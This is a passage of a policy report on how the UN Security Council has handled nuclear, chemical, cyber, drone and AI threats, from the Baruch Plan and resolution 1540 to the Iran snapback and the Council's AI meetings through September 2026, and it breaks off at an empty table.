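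In June 1948 the Council voted 9 to 2 for a draft resolution approving the commission's reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The United States had expected the veto. In a cable published as *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), the State Department told the US delegation to use the debate to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. If the Soviet Union voted yes, the Council was to adjourn while the delegation waited for new instructions. The Soviet Union carried out its first nuclear test in August 1949.

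Baruch's plan would probably have failed even if he had dropped his stand against the veto. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, and one of its diplomats privately told an aide to Baruch that the country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The United States was unwilling to disarm first. Baruch also had no way to remove the veto without Soviet consent, because the new controls needed a treaty that the Soviet Union would have had to join.

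### Resolution 1540

Later treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mostly restrict governments and deal much less with smugglers, rogue scientists or terrorists. This gap looked dangerous after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad.

President George W. Bush had asked for a Council resolution on the problem in September 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members then discussed an American draft for months before showing it to the elected members. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, notes that the final text does not depend on a definition of "terrorist", which UN members have never agreed on. It instead uses "non-State actor", meaning any person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority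 of any State", which covers companies and scientists as well as armed groups.

The Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* unanimously on 28 April 2004, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution begins by affirming that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security, without naming a country or crisis. Its paragraphs differ in legal force.

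| Paragraph | What all states should do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support to non-state actors that try to get or use these weapons | Yes |
| 2 | Pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, owning, moving or using them, or helping others to | Yes |
| 3 | Keep track of dangerous materials, guard them, police borders and control exports | Yes |
| 4 | Report to a committee within six months | No |
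| 6 | Draw up lists of controlled items where necessary | No |
| 8 | Support the existing treaties and tell companies about their duties | No |

A state therefore has to make it a crime for a private laboratory to produce nerve gas. It must also know which firms hold the ingredients, license their export, and control the financing and transport of those exports. These duties have no end date and apply equally to states that never joined the treaties, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

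All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, which was originally set up for no more than two years. The Council has extended its term several times, most recently in November 2022, to 30 November 2032. The committee and a small group of experts record each country's laws in a standard table and put states that need help in touch with states that offer it. The committee does not investigate or punish violations.

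Reporting has improved slowly. By April 2006, a year and a half after the deadline, 62 states had not reported. By 2022 all but a handful had reported at least once. The reports mostly list existing laws and contain little about whether they are enforced. In its reviews, the committee has found that states are better at prohibiting these weapons than at securing the materials, especially biological materials. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state for ignoring the resolution.

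Nobody can say how many attacks the resolution has prevented. It did not stop Islamic State from making and using mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, where the group held territory that no government could police. Five months after the vote, Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) correctly predicted that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether the committee and supporting states could get it carried out worldwide.

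### Was the Council making law for the world?

Treaties bind only the states that join them, but resolution 1540 bound all 191 states then in the UN because the Council's fifteen members had voted for it. India, which was not on the Council, warned in the debate before the vote that the Council was taking on the role of a legislature. Pakistan, a Council member, voted in favour but said that the Council could not legislate for the world. The critics also disliked being told to pass laws by five states that kept their own nuclear weapons.

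Supporters of resolution 1540 replied that a treaty would have taken years and left out the countries most useful to smugglers. The Council had also set a precedent in 2001, when it ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists. States write their own laws under resolution 1540, "in accordance with their national procedures", and a separate paragraph protects their rights and duties under existing treaties.

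The supporters have the better case on legality. The Charter does not limit the Council to one crisis at a time, and the Tadić judges had already read Article 41 broadly. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. The permanent members must also control their own companies and citizens, but the resolution does not restrict their arsenals, and they settled most of the text before others saw it. This is also a practical problem, because the resolution works only if national parliaments pass laws and pay for inspectors, and few of their governments had a vote. Any attempt to copy the resolution for AI would meet the same complaint.

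### How inspectors bring a case to the Council

For governments' own nuclear programmes, the Council relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Most states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons and to let the agency inspect their nuclear material, an arrangement known as safeguards. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who find a problem report it to the agency's 35-member board, which can take the case to the Council. The agency cannot impose penalties itself.

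No state has a veto on the board, so Russia and China can lose a vote on referring a country to the Council and still block action once the case gets there.

The board first reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, after inspectors found that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate, but the programme continued until a 1994 deal with the United States froze it. That deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the NPT, and in February 2003 the board reported it again. Council members could not agree even on a statement, mainly because China objected.

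North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days later. The inspectors had warned the Council more than three years earlier, but it acted only after the test. North Korea has since carried out five more nuclear tests.

The Council moved faster on Iran. The board reported the country in February 2006, and that July the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or bombs. When Iran refused, the Council imposed a series of sanctions over the next four years. These helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. However, separate American and European sanctions on oil and banking probably hurt Iran more than the Council's did.

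On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia, China and Niger voted against, and the Council is unlikely to act. Iran had suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones.

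Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who blamed the alleged violations on those attacks. The bombing helps explain why inspectors cannot safely visit some buildings, but not why Iran has refused to give the agency updated reports on its nuclear material. The board had already found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel started bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

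Iraq is the main case in which the Council sent its own inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991 it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and its longer-range missiles. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 they got Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons too. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and a new team returned in November 2002. The United States and the United Kingdom invaded four months later without waiting for the inspectors to finish. American searchers later found no stockpiles, so the inspections had worked better than almost anyone in Washington had believed.

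Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Council, but there is no equivalent of the IAEA with standing inspectors to check the claim. Russia made such a complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's draft resolution to set up an investigation. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. Little evidence supported the accusation, but even with a better-founded complaint, the Council would have no trusted inspectors' report to start from.

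### The Iran snapback

Under the 2015 deal, the Council would lift its sanctions on Iran, but if Iran later cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them. The negotiators therefore created what diplomats call the snapback, in which the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of on whether to restore them.

Under resolution 2231, any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions came back automatically. Russia and China could not veto their return, because it required no new resolution, but France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto a draft that kept the sanctions lifted.

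The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members said it no longer had the right to do so, and the Council's president declined to act on its request.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the deal, had a stronger claim. They also had to act before 18 October 2025, when the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* was to expire, ten years after the deal's adoption. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes how they used the mechanism that summer.

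| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The three governments notify the Council, which starts the 30 days |
| 8 September | South Korea, as president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Chinese and Russian draft to extend the deal for six months fails by the same margin |
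| 27 September | The sanctions return that evening, New York time |

Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to veto either one. The mechanism still decided the outcome. The nine members that opposed keeping the sanctions lifted were just enough to adopt a resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed any ordinary draft to bring the sanctions back.

The three governments told the Council that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. China, Iran and Russia called the notification "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the snapback by siding with the United States after it left the deal, keeping some national sanctions they should have lifted, and skipping earlier steps for settling disputes.

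The Europeans had the stronger legal argument, though no court has ruled on the dispute. They were still participants in the deal, and the resolution does not say that a participant must have fully complied with the deal in order to complain. Russia and China had a stronger case when they said that the American withdrawal in 2018 had caused the crisis, since Iran had been keeping to the limits until then, but the mechanism did not depend on who was to blame.

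Legally, the sanctions on Iran are back. The United Kingdom counts six resolutions as in force again, according to a United Nations transcript from June 2026, but Russia and China act as if none are. Another United Nations transcript records Russia telling the Council in March 2026 that the two countries had blocked the Council's programme of work for that month and opposed a report by the revived sanctions committee. By September they had in effect stopped the committee's work, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

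The experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions never started work. The Secretary-General proposed names, but the committee did not approve them, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) gives the vote as 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The snapback could restore duties that the Council had already imposed, but the committee still had to reach its decisions by consensus.

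### How vetoes ended monitoring in Syria and North Korea

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. The United States and Russia, Syria's main ally, then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and the Council made the plan binding in a unanimous resolution. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014.

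The attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, a common industrial chemical. The OPCW could say that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. In August 2015 the Council, with Russia's vote, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on those findings.

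The team was investigating a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April, but its mandate was due to end that November. On 24 October Russia vetoed a one-year renewal, saying that the Council should first see the team's report. Two days later the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia then vetoed another one-year renewal on 16 November and a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension on 17 November, and the team shut down.

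Russia correctly complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, and a visit would have strengthened their report. But the team had compared the sarin with Syria's stockpile and found the same chemical markers in both. Russia did not try to get the team another month to investigate further.

The work continued at the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and Wasil and colleagues note that Syria lost some of its rights in the organisation. That penalty was mild compared with the sanctions the Council could have ordered.

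From 2009 a panel of experts monitored the Council's sanctions on North Korea, tracking smuggled coal, illegal ship-to-ship transfers of oil and stolen cryptocurrency. On 28 March 2024 Russia ended the panel by vetoing its annual renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia said that the sanctions were out of date and should have an end date. But by then Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for, and the panel had begun to investigate.

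Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team of their own in October 2024. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military trade between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish what its members' intelligence services know, but it does not answer to the Council, and governments outside the Western camp can more easily dismiss it. The United States now wants something similar for Iran, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

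### Why some measures worked and others did not

The Council got its best results when a permanent member with influence over the target country wanted the same outcome as the other members. Russia pressed Syria to hand over its chemicals in 2013, and both Russia and China supported the pressure that led Iran to make concessions in 2015. Neither country has done the same since its relations with the West broke down. The facts about the 2017 chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun were clearer than most of what the Council had known in 2013, but the Council did not act on them.

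The permanent members have rarely stayed in agreement for as long as the danger lasted, so it matters a great deal which measures continue without a new vote.

| Measure | Needs renewal? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under resolution 1540 | No | In force |
| Resolution 1540 committee | Yes, by November 2032 | At work |
| Sanctions on North Korea | No | In force, but Russia breaks them |
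| North Korea panel | Yes, every year | Ended by veto in 2024 |
| Syria investigators | Yes | Ended by veto in 2017 |
| Sanctions on Iran | No, since the snapback | In force, but Russia and China reject them |
| Iran panel | Yes | Never appointed, and renewal vetoed in 2026 |

The monitors' short mandates let members review costs and adjust the work, but they also gave each permanent member a regular chance to remove investigators who had begun examining its allies or its own conduct. The IAEA and the OPCW survived the same disputes because they have their own treaties, budgets and members, and the Council cannot vote to close them.

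Still, a measure can last without achieving its purpose. North Korea has been under binding sanctions for twenty years and now has dozens of nuclear warheads. Since June 2025, inspectors have been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which the agency last estimated at about 440 kilograms. Resolution 1540 has lasted partly because it requires little of the permanent members beyond controls that most of them already had. The Baruch Plan would have required the two strongest countries to give up control of a weapon that the United States had and the Soviet Union would soon get, and the Council has never adopted a comparable measure.

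## What has the Council done about cyberattacks, drones and terrorists' use of technology?

The Council has responded to cyberattacks and drones mostly by holding meetings. Security Council Report lists 23 meetings on technology from November 2016 to September 2025, of which 14 (61 per cent) were informal. Thirteen of those were Arria-formula meetings, and the other was a closed dialogue on drones that Peru organised in July 2019.

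Members met informally partly because the subject is politically sensitive. Informal meetings also let diplomats question engineers and companies. The Council gets no regular report on technology from the Secretary-General, so it has no fixed occasion for a formal meeting. All five meetings before 2021 were informal, but half of the 18 since then have been formal. Russia is the only permanent member that organised none of the 23 meetings.

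### Two debates on cyber threats

The Council has held two open debates on cyber threats. Estonia, which had suffered a large cyberattack in 2007, organised the first on 29 June 2021. South Korea organised the second on 20 June 2024.

In 2021 most speakers repeated what they had already agreed in the General Assembly and gave little attention to what the Council itself might do. The Assembly has discussed the subject since Russia introduced a resolution on it in 1998. Groups of government experts, and later a working group open to all states, agreed there that international law applies to what states do online. They also wrote eleven voluntary norms, including one that a state should not unlawfully damage critical infrastructure, such as another country's power grid.

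The 2024 debate was more practical. Speakers discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals, hacking during wars and interference in other countries' politics, and asked how these affected the Council's sanctions and peacekeeping missions. By then, hackers had disabled satellite modems across Europe as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and ransomware had crippled much of Costa Rica's government two months later. Costa Rica said the Council's work on protecting civilians in war should cover cyber operations too.

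Neither debate led to an agreed text, but the second led to more focused discussion, including a formal briefing in November 2024 on ransomware in health care.

### How incidents reached the Council

Members have also raised particular incidents, though not often.

| Incident | Who asked for the meeting | Format | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Georgia, October 2019 | Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States, after a letter from Georgia | Closed talks, 5 March 2020 | The three blamed Russia in public; no Council text |
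| Drone attack on the tanker *Mercer Street* off Oman, July 2021 | Six members, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Closed talks, 6 August 2021 | Iran denied responsibility; no Council text |
| Exploding pagers and radios in Lebanon, September 2024 | Lebanon, with Algeria's support | Formal meeting, 20 September 2024 | No Council text |
| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | Poland | Emergency briefing, 12 September 2025 | Russia denied the accusation; no Council text |

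The attack on Georgia hit government bodies, courts, media outlets and companies. In February 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council's president and called on other countries to react, but it did not formally request a meeting. It then consulted some members privately. They considered an open briefing but settled on "any other business", a slot in closed consultations where members can raise almost anything. Afterwards Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia replied that nobody had produced any evidence.

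In Lebanon, thousands of pagers and hand-held radios used by the armed group Hezbollah exploded on 17 and 18 September 2024. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Lebanon accused Israel, whose prime minister later acknowledged the operation. Lebanon described the explosions to the Council as a cyberattack, but that label is doubtful because the attackers had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah received them. The Council could still easily accommodate Lebanon's request because the Middle East was already on its agenda.

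Russia usually wants cyber issues kept in the General Assembly, but at this meeting it suggested that Lebanon use a UN directory of official contacts. The directory lets governments ask each other about a cyber incident before they draw conclusions. By January 2026, 121 states had named someone for it.

Poland requested its meeting after Russian drones crossed its border on the night of 9 September 2025 and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Russia called the allegations baseless. Members could hardly dispute that the drones had entered Poland, because wreckage lay across the east of the country, but they could dispute whether Russia had sent them there deliberately.

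Lebanon and Poland each got a public meeting within three days, while Georgia waited more than four months for a private one. Physical damage probably explains much of the difference. Anyone can photograph a crashed drone, but tracing a cyberattack to a government takes time and often depends on secret intelligence. But physical damage did not always lead to a public meeting. The Council discussed the attack on the *Mercer Street* behind closed doors, even though it killed two crew members.

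Besides discussing drone attacks, the Council has let its own peacekeepers use drones. In 2013 it authorised those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to fly unarmed surveillance drones, partly to watch for weapons crossing the eastern border. At a debate on peacekeeping that Russia organised the following year, some governments welcomed the extra warning that drones gave troops. Others worried about flights over their territory and about who would see the pictures.

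### Letters that stop short of Article 39

Most governments that complain to the Council about a cyberattack send a letter, which the UN circulates, rather than ask for a meeting. Iran has written about Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged its nuclear equipment, and blamed Israel and the United States. Russia has accused other states, mainly the United States, of more than 12 million attacks on its election commission's website. In September 2025 Moldova accused Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation aimed at its parliamentary election.

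States rarely invoke Article 39 in these letters. Security Council Report also found that no state in its main examples called the incident a "use of force" or an "armed attack". Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in September 2022 over an attack on Albanian government computer systems, but it used neither term, although it was an elected member of the Council at the time.

Governments have good reasons for this caution. A state that claims to have suffered an armed attack will be asked whether it plans to strike back and will need convincing proof. Requesting a finding under Article 39 also achieves little if the accused state, or its protector, has a veto. Many of these incidents would meet the weaker test in Article 34, but governments have seldom used that either.

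### Why Estonia dropped its draft

After the 2021 debate, Estonia tried to secure a presidential statement. Its draft expressed concern about malicious uses of computer networks, stressed responsible behaviour by states, noted that existing international law applies to what they do online, and welcomed the work of the General Assembly. Estonia consulted the other members one by one, and most supported its aims.

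Some members feared that a Council text would interfere with the Assembly's negotiations, and members could not agree on the wording about international law. All five permanent members had already accepted in the Assembly that the Charter applies in cyberspace, but they disagree about what follows from that.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that a cyberattack can count as an armed attack, and so justify self-defence, if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. American officials have given the examples of a cyberattack that causes a nuclear meltdown or opens a dam above a town. Russia maintains that states have reached no consensus on this, and China warns against legitimising conflict in cyberspace. Even a short sentence on the law could therefore look like support for one side. Estonia gave up on a presidential statement because all fifteen members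 would have had to agree to it.

Two months before the debate, the Council had avoided the same problem in a resolution on protecting water, power and other services that civilians need in wartime. Several members warned in the discussion that hackers could cut off these services, but the resolution, adopted on 27 April 2021, does not mention cyber operations.

In May 2022 the United States proposed a draft resolution on North Korea. One paragraph would have asked states to stop North Korean hackers from working on their territory, for instance by sending them home. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, mainly because they opposed any new sanctions on North Korea. By March 2026 the Council had adopted no text devoted to cybersecurity. Its only text on technology as a subject in its own right was a presidential statement on science from October 2024.

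### Should the Council deal with cyberattacks?

At the 2024 debate, South Korea spoke for the European Union and 63 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group argued that cyberattacks can worsen existing conflicts and undermine the Council's sanctions and peacekeeping missions. It wanted the Council to follow the threat more closely while leaving the Assembly to develop the rules. The United Arab Emirates wanted an annual report from the Secretary-General, Germany proposed that the Council investigate cyber conflicts, and Slovenia later suggested adding cybercriminals to sanctions lists.

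Egypt warned that the Council should not act as "a legislative body" on matters that need to involve all states. Non-members had made the same complaint about resolution 1540. The objection is a reasonable one to the Council writing rules for cyberspace, but the group of 63 was not asking for that. Only a few governments, including Mozambique, have suggested that the Council should set norms.

China called ransomware "highly specialized and technical" and preferred to discuss it elsewhere. That is a weak reason for the Council not to discuss it, since the Council has spent years on other technical subjects, such as uranium enrichment and the chemistry of sarin.

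Russia argues more broadly that discussing cyber issues in several UN bodies could undo decades of work in the Assembly, where every state takes part. It also says that until investigators can reliably identify attackers, Council meetings may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". The closed talks on Georgia ended much like that. But the Council regularly hears disputed accusations about missiles and massacres, and an investigation of the kind Germany proposed would be a better response than silence. Russia is also one of the states most often accused, so it benefits when the Council does not discuss particular attacks.

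The Assembly's work has also gone less smoothly than Russia implies. Its experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the next year the United States and Russia each won approval for a separate body on the same subject. Members reached consensus in July 2025 on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, but it is meant for general rules and practical cooperation and cannot order anyone to stop an attack.

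Brazil offers the most workable division of roles. It opposes making the Council a second forum for cyber rules, but accepts that the Council may have to respond to "specific cyber incidents that have tangible impacts" on peace. Most of the group of 63 could accept that. Members would still argue about which incidents are serious enough for the Council to respond to, as they did over Georgia.

Security Council Report suggests small arms as a model for dealing with cyber threats, because the General Assembly set the general policy and the Council built it into arms embargoes and peacekeeping missions. The Council first debated small arms in 1999 but did not adopt its first general resolution on them until 2013. At the same pace, a debate on cyber threats in 2021 would lead to a resolution in 2035.

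### Terrorists and technology

Council members have agreed on wording about technology much more easily when terrorists use it. They first did so on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, by unanimously adopting resolution 1373. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them shelter. It also asked states to share information about terrorists' "use of communications technologies".

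Resolution 1373 created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. Since 2004 the committee has had a staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). They assess each country's laws and practice, visit countries with the government's consent, and help arrange training and equipment. Like the committee for resolution 1540, they cannot punish a state that does too little.

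The Council has since added many references to technology, usually in resolutions on terrorism more generally.

| Resolution | Year | What the Council added |
|---|---|---|
| 2129 | 2013 | Terrorists' use of the internet to recruit, raise money and plan attacks |
| 2341 | 2017 | Cybersecurity as part of protecting critical infrastructure |
| 2370 | 2017 | Condemnation of the supply of drones and drone parts to terrorists |
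| 2396 | 2017 | Use of biometric data, such as fingerprints, to identify terrorists |
| 2462 | 2019 | Risks from virtual currencies and crowdfunding |
| 2617 | 2021 | Terrorist drone attacks on infrastructure and public places |

Resolution 2341 is the only Council resolution that contains the word "cybersecurity". Resolution 2396 went furthest, because it obliged states to set up systems for collecting biometric data. Most of the other passages on technology express concern or encourage cooperation.

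The politics are simpler because no permanent member defends Al-Qaida or Islamic State, and neither group has a government to speak for it in the chamber. The Council also had a committee ready to take up each new technology. Agreement has been slower on what people may post online. At a meeting in India in October 2022, the committee promised voluntary guidelines on drones, financial technology, and the internet and social media. It adopted the drone guidelines in December 2023 and the financial technology guidelines in January 2025, but by March 2026 it had not adopted any on the internet and social media. Governments differ widely on how far to control online speech, and international standards for it are much less developed than those for aviation or banking.

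### The statement of 11 September 2026

AI has become a regular topic in the Council's meetings on terrorism. At a meeting early in 2026, speakers warned that Islamic State and its affiliates were using advanced AI, drones and cryptocurrencies, according to a press release (United Nations, 2026). UN officials repeated the warning about AI and drones on 5 August, according to the counter-terrorism committee's summary (United Nations, 2026).

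On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, the Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism. France held the presidency, and its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, told members that terrorists were using "our own innovations against us". Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense negotiations beforehand over which groups to name and what to include about new technology. The Council had also adopted a presidential statement on terrorism in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025), so *Security Council LIVE* and Channel Africa's *Terrorists turn global innovations into weapons, UN warns* were wrong to call the 2026 statement the first in five years.

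Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that, in its new statement, the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, especially the internet, while recognising that technology can also help to fight terrorism. The Council was also concerned that terrorists increasingly use drones to attack critical infrastructure and public places, and to smuggle drugs and weapons.

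News reports differ on whether the Council mentioned AI by name. Xinhua's summary does not include it. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a sentence that lists AI alongside drones, satellites and social media, but attributes it to a "press statement", which is less formal than a presidential statement. Xinhua's account is the safer guide because it correctly identifies the text as a presidential statement and describes it in more detail.

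Much of the wording that Xinhua reports is old. The call for states to "act cooperatively" against terrorists' use of technology closely follows a resolution from 2014, and the passage on drone "attacks against, and incursions into" infrastructure follows resolution 2617 from 2021. Negotiators often reuse agreed language because governments can't easily object to words they have already accepted. They would have found it harder to do this for AI, because the Council had much less agreed language on it.

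## What has the Council done about AI, and where do its members disagree?

The Council has discussed AI repeatedly since 2023 but appears never to have adopted a resolution or presidential statement about it. The closest it has come is its October 2024 statement on science, and accounts of later meetings mention no new text on AI. The Council has no agenda item for AI, so it holds these meetings under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security".

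The table lists the four main formal meetings devoted to AI.

| Date | Convened by | Format | Outside experts who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Yejin Choi (Stanford University) |
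| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |

### The first three meetings

James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Clark told members that governments could not leave AI development to private companies. Zeng wanted the UN to take the central role in governing AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported creating a new UN body for AI and asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

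Antony Blinken, the American Secretary of State, chaired the second meeting in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of warnings about loss of control, gave members a more optimistic account than they would hear two years later. In the British speech that day, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, a compliment no American official would welcome now. His thanks extended to the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had sponsored that March.

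At the end of August 2025, South Korea intended to hold the third meeting as a briefing, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that by the eve of the meeting South Korea had changed it to an open debate. So many governments asked to speak that the debate had to resume twice. This partly answered the usual complaint that fifteen states were discussing a technology that affects everyone.

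President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the debate. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the opening session, records Guterres asking for human control over every use of force, common rules for military AI, protection against fabricated images and audio in conflicts, and help for countries that lack computing power. He also repeated the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

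The two scientists at the debate had different worries. Bengio told members that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years, and that nobody yet knew how to build systems that would always follow instructions. Bengio also asked for research on technical ways for rival countries to verify that each is keeping an agreement. Choi was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, which work poorly in many languages. Choi wanted governments to pay for smaller systems that learn from less data, and for computers that universities and poorer countries could share.

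Lee raised both concerns in his speech. He compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a companion or a predator, and warned that countries left behind could end up on the wrong side of a "silicon curtain".

The Council debate was one of several UN meetings on AI that week. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes the meetings as a major effort to assess the technology and consider limits on it. The day after the debate, the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum it had created in August 2025 along with a scientific panel on AI. The Council had no follow-up to its debate planned.

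Members have also met informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an Arria-formula meeting in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation, and Greece led another in April 2025 on safe and trustworthy AI. On 2 September 2026 the Council held a closed informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The Center on International Cooperation considers it easier for the Council to start with such uses than with rules on military AI, because the permanent members are developing military AI themselves.

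### What members have put in writing

The Council adopted the presidential statement of October 2024 under Switzerland's presidency. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, chaired a briefing on 21 October on how scientific developments might affect peace and security. In the statement, members committed in general terms to pay more attention to such developments. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2024) called the experts' presentations "very inspiring" and said that new technology brought both opportunities and challenges to peace. No government would dispute that, which helps explain why all fifteen members could agree on a text about science in general.

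Far fewer members joined a narrower statement on AI and international peace and security. Slovenia issued it jointly with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's term. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four governments recognised that AI could transform international security and acknowledged serious risks from irresponsible use.

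The joint statement of December 2025 has no legal standing as a Council text, since any group of members can issue one. The list of members who did not join is more informative than the statement itself. Only four members joined, and France was the only permanent member among them. The United Kingdom and South Korea did not join, though each had convened a meeting on AI. A presidential statement would have needed the agreement of the other eleven members, including the United States, which had told the Council three months earlier that it rejected international control of AI.

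### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France used its Council presidency in September 2026 to convene what the Center on International Cooperation calls the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Earlier meetings had covered a wide range of topics, from deepfakes to food shortages.

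By then, AI was widely discussed at the UN. Of the 194 speeches in that year's General Assembly debate, 128 mentioned it, up from only five speeches four years earlier. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and inequality. The incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia made the subject more urgent.

The outside speakers were Bengio and the heads of three American companies. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cited a Reuters report that two Chinese companies were also expected to brief members. But Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting (2026) names only the other four guests, and China's state news agency is very unlikely to have left out Chinese companies if they had spoken. Their absence was a loss because common standards for frontier AI would need Chinese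 developers to follow them, and members did not hear from those developers whether they would.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the four speakers requested.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
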